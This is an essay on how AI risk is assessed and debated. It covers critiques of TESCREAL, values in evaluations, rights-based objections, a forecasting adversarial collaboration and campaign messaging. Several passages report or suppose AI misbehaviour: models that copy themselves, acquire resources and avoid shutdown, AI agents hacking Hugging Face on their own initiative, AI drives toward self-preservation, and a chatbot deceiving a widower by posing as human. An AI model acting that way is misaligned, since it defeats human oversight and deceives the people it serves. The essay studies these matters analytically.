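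The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* replies that judging an idea by its eugenicist origins is a genetic fallacy. By that reasoning, it argues, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too. This is a good answer to someone who rejects arguments about AI risk because of where those arguments came from. It doesn't answer the claim that people in these movements hold discriminatory attitudes now, which could affect what they build and whom they protect.

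Brennan grants in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that the label reveals assumptions many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. But the label covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who blames advocates of delay for deaths that AI could have prevented. It is therefore little help in predicting whether a developer will slow down.

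A developer's character might be a better guide to which harms it will count. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the movements' concern with catastrophe has shaped the safety frameworks that leading developers publish, and identifies only two exceptions. One is Nvidia's, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale and sends such cases to an ethics committee. This pattern fits the critique, but companies may also have written these documents only for catastrophes and dealt with discrimination elsewhere. Their spending on addressing discrimination and their testing for it would help show which explanation is right.

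*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) records some critics' argument that elites worry about human extinction because their privilege makes other harms from AI unlikely to reach them first. This might explain why rich people pay so much attention to extinction, but it doesn't show that they overestimate the risk. Brennan thinks the main disagreement is factual, since anyone who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change. Yet Brennan's essay ends by calling the disagreement entirely one about what utopia should look like, which is a difference in values. The disagreement is probably about both facts and values.

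Gebru has since made the more specific accusation, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), that AI executives exaggerate their systems' powers and lobby to police themselves so that they can avoid liability under existing laws. People can check this against what each company asks legislators to do. Two months later Amodei wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that new AI rules should not weaken existing liability. That is some evidence against the accusation in Anthropic's case, though Anthropic's lobbying over the wording of an actual bill would be better evidence.

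Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do everything, because nobody can say what it should and should not be used for. They recommend building systems with well-defined purposes instead. Their argument about testing is the part of their paper that bears most directly on risk, and it doesn't depend on anyone's ideology, because a developer with admirable beliefs would have the same trouble testing an AGI.

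## Whether risk analysis can be neutral, and what it leaves out

Suppose an honest auditor tests whether a new AI model can help novices make a biological weapon, and the results are reassuring but not conclusive. The auditor must decide whether to call the ability "ruled out". In 2025, Anthropic said it could not do this for Claude Opus 4. Since the 1950s, philosophers have argued about whether scientists can make such decisions without judging how bad a mistake would be. Values affect how much evidence analysts demand and which harms they count, but this doesn't entitle analysts to change an estimate to suit a preference. An estimate of harm may also completely miss objections to AI that concern rights or principles.

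### How much evidence is enough

Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. It can't be zero because there is always a gap between the evidence and the theory, as the philosopher Heather Douglas (2009) notes in *Science Wars and Policy Wars*.

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists have to make ethical judgements as part of their work. They can never completely verify a hypothesis, so to accept one they must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Even a perfect scientist would have to make this judgement, so Rudner's argument doesn't rely on scientists' feelings and biases, which a critic could dismiss as faults to correct.

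The auditor's decision has the same structure. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the ability, *L* the cost of ruling the ability out when the model has it, and *B* the benefit lost by not ruling it out when the model lacks it. Ruling it out is better on average when *p* × *L* is less than (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). In this invented case, *B* is $50 million and *p* is 3% after testing for each of two abilities.

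| Ability | Cost of wrongly ruling it out | Highest acceptable *p* | Decision at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing convincing spam | $200 million | 20% | Ruled out |
| Helping novices make a weapon | $10 billion | 0.5% | Not ruled out |

The evidence is equally strong in both rows, which differ only in how serious a mistake would be. An auditor could avoid thinking about that by using the customary 5% limit for everything. But such limits rest on convention, as Rudner points out, and the auditor would be treating a weapon and an advertisement for fake watches as equally serious.

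### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, never accept or reject them, and leave the decision to others. He imagined a laboratory testing a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate a child needs more confidence in the batch than a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey. The laboratory can't meet both needs by accepting or rejecting the batch, but if it reports a probability, each can decide separately.

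This is a strong argument for reporting probabilities in AI evaluations too. One company may plan to offer the model only to customers whose identity it has checked, so that a mistake would cost $500 million. Another may plan to publish the weights, with a possible cost of $10 billion. If *B* is still $50 million, the highest acceptable *p* is about 9% for the first company and 0.5% for the second. Both can use the figure of 3%, but the words "ruled out" would mislead the company that wants to publish. Jeffrey's proposal also fits Paté-Cornell's advice to keep facts separate from preferences.

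Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

In *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, MacGillivray (2019) defends value-neutral risk assessment against the objection, arguing that analysts can combine their uncertainty about a probability into a single figure and say how much they expect new data to change it. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) respond in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that an analyst still has to decide how many possible sources of error to consider before giving a figure. This is true, but the decision matters more in some cases than in others. If further checks would raise the estimate from 3% to 4%,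 neither company should change its plans, but if they would lower it to 0.3%, the company that wants to publish should go ahead.

### Judgements inside the data

Douglas has a stronger reply to Jeffrey. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she points out that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave a dioxin to rats for two years, examined slides of their livers for tumours, and published the results in 1978. A pathologist re-examined the slides from the female rats for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven other pathologists re-examined them in 1990 at the paper industry's request.

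The three readings of the same slides produced different tumour counts. Even with newly revised definitions, the seven pathologists disagreed so often that they resorted to majority votes. The 1990 reading led Maine to relax its regulations.

A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will raise few false alarms but may miss cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. Calling them all cancerous may lead regulators to impose needless costs on industry. It often helps to hide from pathologists which rats received the chemical, because any errors then tend to fall equally on treated and untreated animals. In this study, though, the higher doses had visibly damaged the rats' livers, so the pathologists could recognize the slides from those animals.

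An AI auditor faces similar choices. Suppose the model answers 200 questions about weapons, and experts find 10 answers clearly useful to a novice and 14 borderline. The model's success rate is 5% if the auditor counts only the clearly useful answers and 12% if the auditor includes the borderline ones. The auditor could mix in answers written by people so that the experts don't know which are the model's, but the experts might recognize its style. The auditor must also decide whether to remove the model's safeguards before testing and how long to spend looking for better prompts.

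The number of tests also matters. Douglas notes that a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal that a chemical causes cancer in one extra rat in 100. Similarly, a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 61% chance of failing all of its first 50. The auditor would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and 459 for a 99% chance. More attempts reduce the chance of missing the ability without increasing false alarms, but somebody has to decide how many are worth paying for.

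MacGillivray recommends that analysts use several models and vary their assumptions. The auditor could therefore report both 5% and 12%. This works well for a few choices, but ten choices, each with two reasonable options, produce 1,024 combinations. Hicks and colleagues argue that somebody must decide which ones to examine.

A client's wish to launch is still no reason for an auditor to conclude that an ability has been ruled out. Elliott (2011) describes Douglas's distinction between two roles for values. A value plays a direct role when it is itself a reason to accept a claim, and an indirect role when it affects only how much evidence to demand. Many philosophers who accept the argument from inductive risk defend only the indirect role in deciding whether to accept a claim. An auditor who includes the borderline answers because missing a weapon would be worse than delaying a product is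 using a value indirectly.

That is a reasonable place to draw the line, as long as the auditor discloses the choice so that officials don't add the same caution twice.

### Which harms count, and for how long

Defenders of neutral assessment don't claim that every part of risk analysis is neutral. MacGillivray considers it ludicrous to deny that values affect which risks people prioritize, which options they consider and how they evaluate the consequences.

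Imagine that a city is considering an AI system that searches camera footage for suspects. Each year it would prevent 10 deaths but cause the police to detain 2,000 innocent people for a day. Introducing it would also put 600 people out of work, at a one-off cost of $200,000 each. If each death counts as $10 million, the results in millions of dollars are:

| What the city counts | Each wrongful detention counts as $10,000 | Each wrongful detention counts as $60,000 |
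|---|---|---|
| Deaths only, one year | +100 | +100 |
| Deaths, liberty and work, one year | −40 | −140 |
| Deaths, liberty and work, ten years | +680 | −320 |

Everyone could agree on the predictions and still disagree about the system. At the lower price for detention, the judgment depends on whether the city looks ahead one year or ten, and over ten years it also depends on which price the city uses. Economists can study what people pay to reduce their risk of death, but it is less clear what they could study to put a price on a day of liberty.

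Analysts have often left out harms that mattered to people. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) describes a 1987 accident in Brazil in which two men opened a capsule of radioactive caesium. Four people died and 50 needed treatment for contamination. A count of deaths and injuries would leave out the $20 million cleanup and the 50% fall in the wholesale value of the state's farm products.

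The same report describes a plan to build a soil decontamination plant in Chester, Pennsylvania, a largely poor and African American city that already had two oil refineries and a waste incinerator. State officials proposed to estimate the extra health risk from the new plant. Residents objected that they already bore more than their share of pollution, and federal officials agreed to study the total. The state's approach resembles estimating marginal risk, which can hide a large total risk.

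Some value judgements are hard to notice because they look technical. Under one common test, hiring software counts as unfair if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) trace the 80% to legal precedent and tradition, and say there is no evidence that it represents unfairness better than 70% or 90% would. Software that selected 50% of men and 42% of women would pass at 80% but fail at 90%.

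### "Hazard" and "risk"

Kaplan and Garrick distinguished risk from hazard so that analysts would take probability into account. The political theorist Langdon Winner argues in *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986) that changing the word also changes the dispute. People call a deep pit beside children's path to school a hazard and insist that someone fill it or fence it off. If they call it a risk instead, they start to weigh the chance of an accident against the cost of a fence.

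Winner thinks this follows from how people ordinarily use the word "risk." Investors and gamblers take risks in the hope of gain, so the word suggests that someone has accepted a danger to get a benefit. People who use it to criticize a factory tacitly accept that the factory does some good and that they receive part of it.

He also thinks the word leaves the burden of proof on the objector. Industry has polluted for so long that people treat pollution as normal, and anyone who wants a change has to prove harm. Scientific caution makes harm harder to prove. If researchers insist on no more than a 5% chance of being wrong, a dangerous practice is in effect presumed safe until someone proves otherwise.

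Winner gives the example of Love Canal, an abandoned chemical dump in New York State. A geneticist found that the chemicals might be responsible for much of the chromosome damage among residents, but urged caution because the study had no contemporary control group. The people studying the effects had to be scrupulous, even though the companies may have dumped the chemicals recklessly.

Winner's argument is most convincing when the harm has already happened. If police jail an innocent man because software misidentified him, his lawyer has little reason to discuss a "risk of misidentification". But Winner accepted the word "risk" for uncertain dangers, such as possible accidents in early genetic engineering, and by the same reasoning it suits a possible AI takeover.

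Risk language can be used to support restrictions as well as to oppose them. Nuclear regulators talk about risk and still require companies to show that their plants are safe, so the word "risk" doesn't have to put the burden of proof on objectors. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, observes that people worried about existential risk have persuaded lawmakers and journalists more successfully than sceptics have.

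Salvaggio complains that talk of "safety" makes AI policy seem apolitical, and that people discuss laws to stop AI from controlling society but avoid asking whether AI companies might control it. Winner similarly argued that debate over the safety of nuclear power crowded out other social questions. A risk analysis could include the concentration of corporate power in its list of harms, but only if someone thought to add it.

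### An investor's appeal to marginal risk

Companies have an obvious reason to prefer language that favours existing practice. Winner quotes an advertisement in which the oil company Mobil pointed out that lawnmowers, bathtubs and other household necessities caused almost a million accidents a year. Mobil also mocked calls for a "risk-free society", though Winner couldn't recall anyone demanding one.

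A more sophisticated example is *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) by Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Casado argues that regulators should focus on marginal risk, and depart from existing rules only once they understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Parts of this are sensible. Existing rules already cover much of what people do with AI, unnecessary rules have drawbacks, and some people did exaggerate the danger of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

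Casado uses "marginal risk" to mean a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. The term usually means the extra risk compared with a stated alternative, which is how Kapoor and colleagues use it. If AI doubled annual fraud losses from $10 billion to $20 billion, the marginal risk would be $10 billion in the usual sense, but it might be zero in Casado's sense because fraud isn't new.

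His default also favours his firm. He wrote that discussion of AI's marginal risks still rested largely on research questions and hypotheticals. Under his rule, that lack of research prevents new regulation. He doesn't hold the benefits to the same standard. He calls AI "tremendously safe" and suggests that aggressive investment might be the best policy, without asking how much of the benefit people would still get under stricter rules.

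The firm's interest is a good reason to check the definition and the default, and to ask what evidence would change the conclusion, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Casado gives no level of marginal risk that would justify a new rule. The same checks apply to a developer of closed models that calls open ones dangerous. Casado rightly warns about regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves.

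### Acts that are wrong whatever follows

People can accept every figure in an outcome analysis and still object to the act itself. The National Academies give the example of adding fluoride to public water. Some opponents doubt that it is safe, but others object that it takes away each person's choice about exposure to a chemical, and they would still object even with better evidence about its effects on teeth.

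Deception can be wrong in the same way. Jorge, a lonely widower, talks every evening to a friend he met online. He doesn't know the friend is an AI, designed by a company to pose as a human. He is happier than before and will never find out. An outcome table would probably show a benefit, but many people would say the company has wronged him, because he was entitled to the truth when he decided whom to trust.

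A right can protect a few people from harm even when harming them would bring small benefits to many others. Suppose a company could improve its AI by training it on secret recordings of 1,000 therapy patients, who would never know. If 100 million users each gained $1 worth of better service, the total gain of $100 million would exceed the harm unless the average patient's loss was at least $100,000. Someone who believes in a right to privacy would reject this calculation, because they don't think the users' gains entitle the company to the recordings.

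Other people think that only humans should make certain decisions. Elena opposed AI sentencing even though she accepted that the system made fewer errors than judges. She might add that a judge can answer for a sentence and understand what it means to lose one's freedom, and that making fewer errors would not enable a machine to do either.

Scientists accept similar limits on their own work. Douglas notes that experimenting on people without their consent is unethical because of what it does to them, not because the results might be misleading, so the objection holds even when the knowledge would be valuable.

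The main difficulty is that acting on a principle may harm someone other than the person who holds it. If the AI system would have acquitted innocent people whom human judges convict, those people go to prison partly because of Elena's view. She can reply that failing to prevent an injustice is different from committing one, though people who judge only by outcomes may not accept this.

### Constraints and prices

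An analyst can try to treat rights as constraints by removing every option that violates one and then choosing the best of the rest. This works well for deliberate acts. For example, a company can refuse to build a chatbot that claims to be human, whatever the expected profit.

Constraints are harder to apply when violations happen by accident. Nobody intends the camera system to detain innocent people, but any method of policing will sometimes do so. A rule against any chance of wrongful detention would forbid all policing. The city could instead cap the number of wrongful detentions, but it would then be setting a risk tolerance for violations of a right, and would have to decide what benefit justified it.

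The alternative is to treat each violation as a bad outcome and give it a price. If a company counts each lie as a loss of $1,000, any lie that brings in more than $1,000 is worth telling under the analysis. Making the price infinite doesn't solve the problem, because a 0.01% chance of an infinite loss has the same expected value as a 50% chance. A careful company and a reckless one would then be rated the same.

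Assigning a numerical weight to deception also turns the rule "do not deceive people" into the goal "minimize deception". Suppose lying to one innocent customer would let a company expose a fraud before it deceived 100 people. The lie would score better in the analysis because fewer people would be deceived. Someone who treats honesty as a constraint would refuse to lie, because the rule is about how the company itself may treat people.

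Outcome analysis can still inform people who hold such principles. If human sentencing led to 200 more wrongful convictions a year than AI sentencing, Elena and voters should know that. An analyst can calculate the harm that results from following a principle without deciding whether the principle justifies it. The National Academies add that a report should discuss even outcomes that nobody can analyse systematically, so that readers don't assume the risk is zero.

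### Stating the values openly

Defenders of neutral assessment have a good answer to much of this criticism. MacGillivray wants analysts to choose methods for accuracy alone, disclose their choices, and put society's values into a separate decision analysis where everyone can see them. In the camera example, the analyst could report, without choosing a value for liberty, that over ten years the system does more good than harm if a wrongful detention counts as a harm of less than $44,000. Readers could then compare that figure with their own view. The analyst could also show the result for people who would accept no increase in wrongful detentions, whatever the benefit.

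Rudner made a similar recommendation, though he argued from the opposing position. He thought scientists could be objective only by being precise about which value judgements they were making and which they might have made instead.

Publishing several sets of values leaves open who should choose them. A company could publish five sets that all favour its product. MacGillivray also asks what authority unelected scientists have to decide which consequences are worse. Hicks and colleagues answer that the values could instead come from an agency's legal duties or from the people affected, which is more democratic than leaving the choice to whoever runs the test.

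MacGillivray objects that public exercises have mostly dealt with how to frame a problem, not with technical inference. Hicks and colleagues agree that involving the public in technical inference needs more work, and compare it to informed consent in medical research. Consent is often difficult to obtain properly, but institutions responded with training and review boards instead of abandoning the principle. A citizens' panel on AI could decide how much worse it would be to miss a dangerous ability than to delay a harmless model. The auditor could use that ratio, and the panel wouldn't have to grade 200 answers about weapons itself.

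### Two National Research Council reports

The US National Research Council, which conducts studies for the National Academies, has advised the government on how to organize risk analysis in several reports, including ones in 1983 and 1996. Congress requested the 1983 study after disputes over substances such as saccharin and asbestos. According to the council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), the 1983 report recommended that agencies keep a conceptual distinction between assessing a risk and managing it, publish their assessments before making decisions, have outside scientists review the assessments, and follow uniform guidelines.

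The distinction didn't require separate organisations. According to the letter introducing the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), the basic problem was incomplete data, which reorganising the agencies would not fix.

*Understanding Risk*, the 1996 report, treated deliberation as equal in importance to analysis. It warned that an agency could do sound science but not "the right science" if it studied a question that didn't matter to the people affected. It therefore said that officials, experts and those people should discuss which problem to study, which harms to include and what to assume when data are missing. The report also said that anyone who wanted to restrict participation should have to justify it, though it accepted standard procedures for routine decisions.

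The two reports are more compatible than they may seem, because the 1996 report still called for protecting analysis from political pressure to bias the findings. Its main change was to involve the public before analysts had settled the question.

The evidence that this works is limited. The National Academies acknowledged that nobody had carefully evaluated many of their examples and that there was no clear definition of success. Hicks and colleagues also cite Douglas, who observed that the report doesn't discuss how much evidence is enough, the question the AI auditor needs answered. Douglas went on to describe a case in which people had successfully included that question.

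Under the 1983 approach, the auditor would publish the test results and have outside experts review them before the company decided whether to release the model. Under the 1996 approach, biosecurity experts, hospital staff and the model's likely users would also help choose the tests and decide how to count borderline answers. They should do this before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the company could compare the 5% and 12% results and argue for whichever rule suited it.

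Once people have settled those questions, an auditor who wants the model to launch and one who wants to stop the launch should count the same number of useful answers. Even this modest neutrality may be incomplete, since the seven pathologists had shared definitions and still needed to vote. But an auditor can publish the votes, so that readers know whether the experts judged an answer harmless by seven to none or by four to three.

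## Whether outcome analysis helps opponents agree

Two people can accept the same test results and still disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. In 2023, researchers had 22 people with opposing views spend two months arguing about outcomes and probabilities, and the two sides ended almost as far apart as they began. But the exercise did show where they disagreed. People with very different estimates can also sometimes agree in advance on what to do if a warning sign appears. Talking about extinction seems to be a poor way to win public support, which is a separate task from getting opponents to agree.

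### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It followed the institute's 2022 tournament, in which neither side materially changed the other's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Critics had suggested that the tournament's participants didn't engage enough or didn't understand the arguments.

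The institute recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. It also recruited 11 "concerned" researchers whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse, such as a fall in population to below 1 million, that lasted at least a million years.

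Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
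| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even this small change had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4.

Both groups could describe the other side's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. But the institute had chosen people with strong, opposing views, and undecided people might have moved more. Small shifts are also common when scientists try this method on other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars looking back on such projects said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

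### What would change their minds

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones. Nearly all of those will have an answer by 2030. This table shows the median chance of catastrophe that each group said it would give after learning the answer.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: if yes | Concerned: if no | Skeptics: if yes | Skeptics: if no |
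|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 6% | 32% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 40% | 19% | 0.2% | 0.12% |

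If alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, became less worried, the concerned group would too, but the median skeptic's estimate would stay the same. Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such a change as a sign of new evidence, rather than meaning that they would simply follow their peers.

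Some popular topics mattered very little. The median participant in each group said that neither average US economic growth of 4% a year nor a law requiring tests before release would change their estimate of the risk. Two people could therefore argue about AI's effect on growth without getting any closer to agreement about the risk of extinction.

The question about copying, resources and shutdown was the best one for bringing the groups together. It depends on findings from METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or from a similar group. Two participants, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael, show how it works.

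| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A positive finding would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A negative finding, which both think is more likely, would bring them closer. On average, the answer should narrow the gap by about one percentage point, or roughly 5%. Most of the convergence would therefore come from concerned people becoming less worried after years without bad news.

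It is unclear how well people can predict their own reactions. Participants twice estimated the chance of existential catastrophe if AI had already caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. The median estimate among concerned participants was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour, which is lower than the group's original estimate. Some may have reasoned that early disasters would prompt governments to act.

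### What has happened since

At least one of the questions now seems to have an answer. That question was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving one of several famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution. The result appears to qualify, though a panel of experts is to make the final decision.

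The skeptics had thought this success more likely than the concerned group did, with medians of 20% and 10%. It should do little to settle their dispute, because neither group had expected it to change their estimates of the risk much. The median skeptic had expected to move from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant had expected to end up at 20%, slightly lower than without the success.

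A forecast from the 2022 tournament favors the AI experts instead. The superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the AI experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, earlier than both groups expected, but the experts were closer. Neither result is much help in judging who is right about extinction, since the two sides disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do.

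The question about copying, resources and shutdown remains open until the end of 2030. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which showed that AI agents can break into other organizations' computers. The hack does not settle the question, because evaluators must find three specific abilities.

Another question was whether a developer would disable or destroy an expensive model after it sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. The Hugging Face attack might count as such behaviour. OpenAI then paused some training, according to Axios, but it is unclear whether a pause counts as disabling a model. So people who agree in advance on what to look for can still disagree about whether it has happened.

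### Where the groups still differed

The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They also had similar estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people very unhappy within 1,000 years, at 30% for skeptics and 40% for the concerned group.

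The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Skeptics tended to think that the world changes slowly, that killing everyone is hard, and that societies would respond to danger before it was too late. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments about how a more intelligent agent would behave.

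One concerned participant observed that the two groups also had different defaults. Skeptics often listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group listed the things that would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose there are five independent steps, each with a 50% chance. The probability of catastrophe is about 3% if catastrophe requires all five, and about 97% if survival requires all five. The argument therefore has to be about which list describes the world better.

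One skeptic thought the difference in estimates shouldn't affect policy, because a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". The groups' median estimates for a disaster of that size were 1% and 32%. If other skeptics felt the same way, the two sides could have agreed on much of what governments should do. But the project measured changes in probability estimates, not in support for policies, so it may have missed the agreement that matters most to a legislature.

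### Whether more knowledge would help

Some people think experts disagree about AI risk because many of them don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

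The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with AI safety research. Overall, 63% of participants had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. Field concludes that explanations of AI safety should begin with basic concepts.

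That might help some experts, but the survey doesn't show that it would make them more worried, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Only about 10% of those invited took part, and most of the few safety researchers among them came from a single fellowship programme. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration are a counterexample, since they spent weeks studying the arguments and barely changed their estimates.

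Most of Field's respondents (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, although 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. At least 20% must therefore have held both views.

At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to people who were new to the subject. A moderator then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the moderator, compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

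| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most, but the talk didn't bring the audience closer to agreement. Beforehand, people's estimates had no significant relationship with how much they knew. Afterwards, those who knew less gave higher estimates, which created a gap between newcomers and experts.

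The results are weak evidence about the general public, because the participants had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. There was no comparison group, so the researchers can't tell whether a talk in moral terms would have had a larger or smaller effect.

This audience also agreed more about whether reducing AI risk should be a priority than about how large the risk was. Before the talk, 43% put the risk below 40%, yet 93% of the audience thought reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

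### Agreeing on what to do if a sign appears

People who disagree about a probability can make a conditional commitment, a promise to take a stated action if a defined event occurs. Suppose a government proposes to impose strict limits on AI development if evaluators find that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In the adversarial collaboration, the median skeptic gave this finding a 1% chance by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. If the limits would cost $50 billion, the skeptic expects the promise to cost only $500 million on average, because they doubt it will have to be kept, while the concerned participant expects it to cost $12.5 billion.

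Both also have a reason to want the limits if the finding comes. In the earlier invented example, strict limits were worth imposing if the chance of disaster was above about 0.8%. If the same threshold applied here, the skeptic would reject the limits today, with an estimate of 0.1%, but support them after the finding, with an estimate of 1%. The concerned participant would want the limits now, but might accept the conditional promise as better than nothing.

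Anthropic made a commitment of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising stronger protection against theft and misuse for any model that could significantly help novices make weapons of mass destruction. It couldn't rule this out for Claude Opus 4, so it released that model with the stronger protections in May 2025. Anthropic kept the commitment, partly because it treated doubt as enough to trigger the protections. If it had required proof, it could have released the model with weaker protections while the tests remained inconclusive.

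The same policy once included a more demanding promise, that Anthropic would pause training if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped the promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would do little good if its competitors carried on. That may be true, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise. A company can rewrite its own policy just when it becomes hard to keep, but changing a law would at least require legislators to agree.

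Conditional commitments also fail if the sign comes too late or never comes. Someone who expects a dangerous AI to hide its abilities has little reason to rely on a test for them. One skeptic in the collaboration thought a model might have all three abilities "only barely", so the parties would need to define, before they know the result, how well it must perform.

### Which messages move people

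A person who has decided which policy to support may still need to persuade others. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Participants repeatedly saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling, to show which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition.

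Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to dangers they haven't experienced. They recommend campaigning on everyday harms to build demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks.

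The test measured which messages people picked, not whether anyone signed a petition. It also ranked messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked one might still persuade some people. Trippenbach and colleagues also held focus groups, in which people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The researchers want to mobilize the public to reduce AI risk, including existential risk, so they had no obvious motive to make that theme look weak.

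This is a political problem for people who use outcome analysis. If they conclude that extinction is the largest expected harm, the subject they most want to discuss may be the one least likely to win support. A campaigner can reasonably choose a different message, as long as the message is true and the policy would help with the harm the message mentions. For example, a campaigner could honestly win parents' support for a rule requiring companies to test models for both dangerous advice to children and help with weapons. A law against replacing workers with AI might be more popular, but it could leave the danger from weapons unchanged.

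The popularity of a message doesn't show which policy is best. Judging which policy is best also isn't enough to decide what to campaign for. In the dispute over open-weight models, for example, some people who thought a release harmful still advised against campaigning to stop it.

### Moral language in campaigns

The message tests compared different topics. They did not compare moral framing with outcome framing. Losing a job and dying in a catastrophe are both outcomes, and a campaigner could describe either in moral terms.

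Supporters of moral language can point to the civil rights movement, whose central claims were about justice. Trippenbach and colleagues cite civil rights among the causes that campaigners pushed onto the political agenda. Moral conviction can also get people to act when the likely effect of acting is small. One more person at a protest rarely changes a law, so someone who considered only that effect might stay at home, but a person who thought silence was wrong would still go. Advocates who soften their language by hedging every proposal may also hide what they think, and people who find a proposal abhorrent may be angry however politely its supporters put it.

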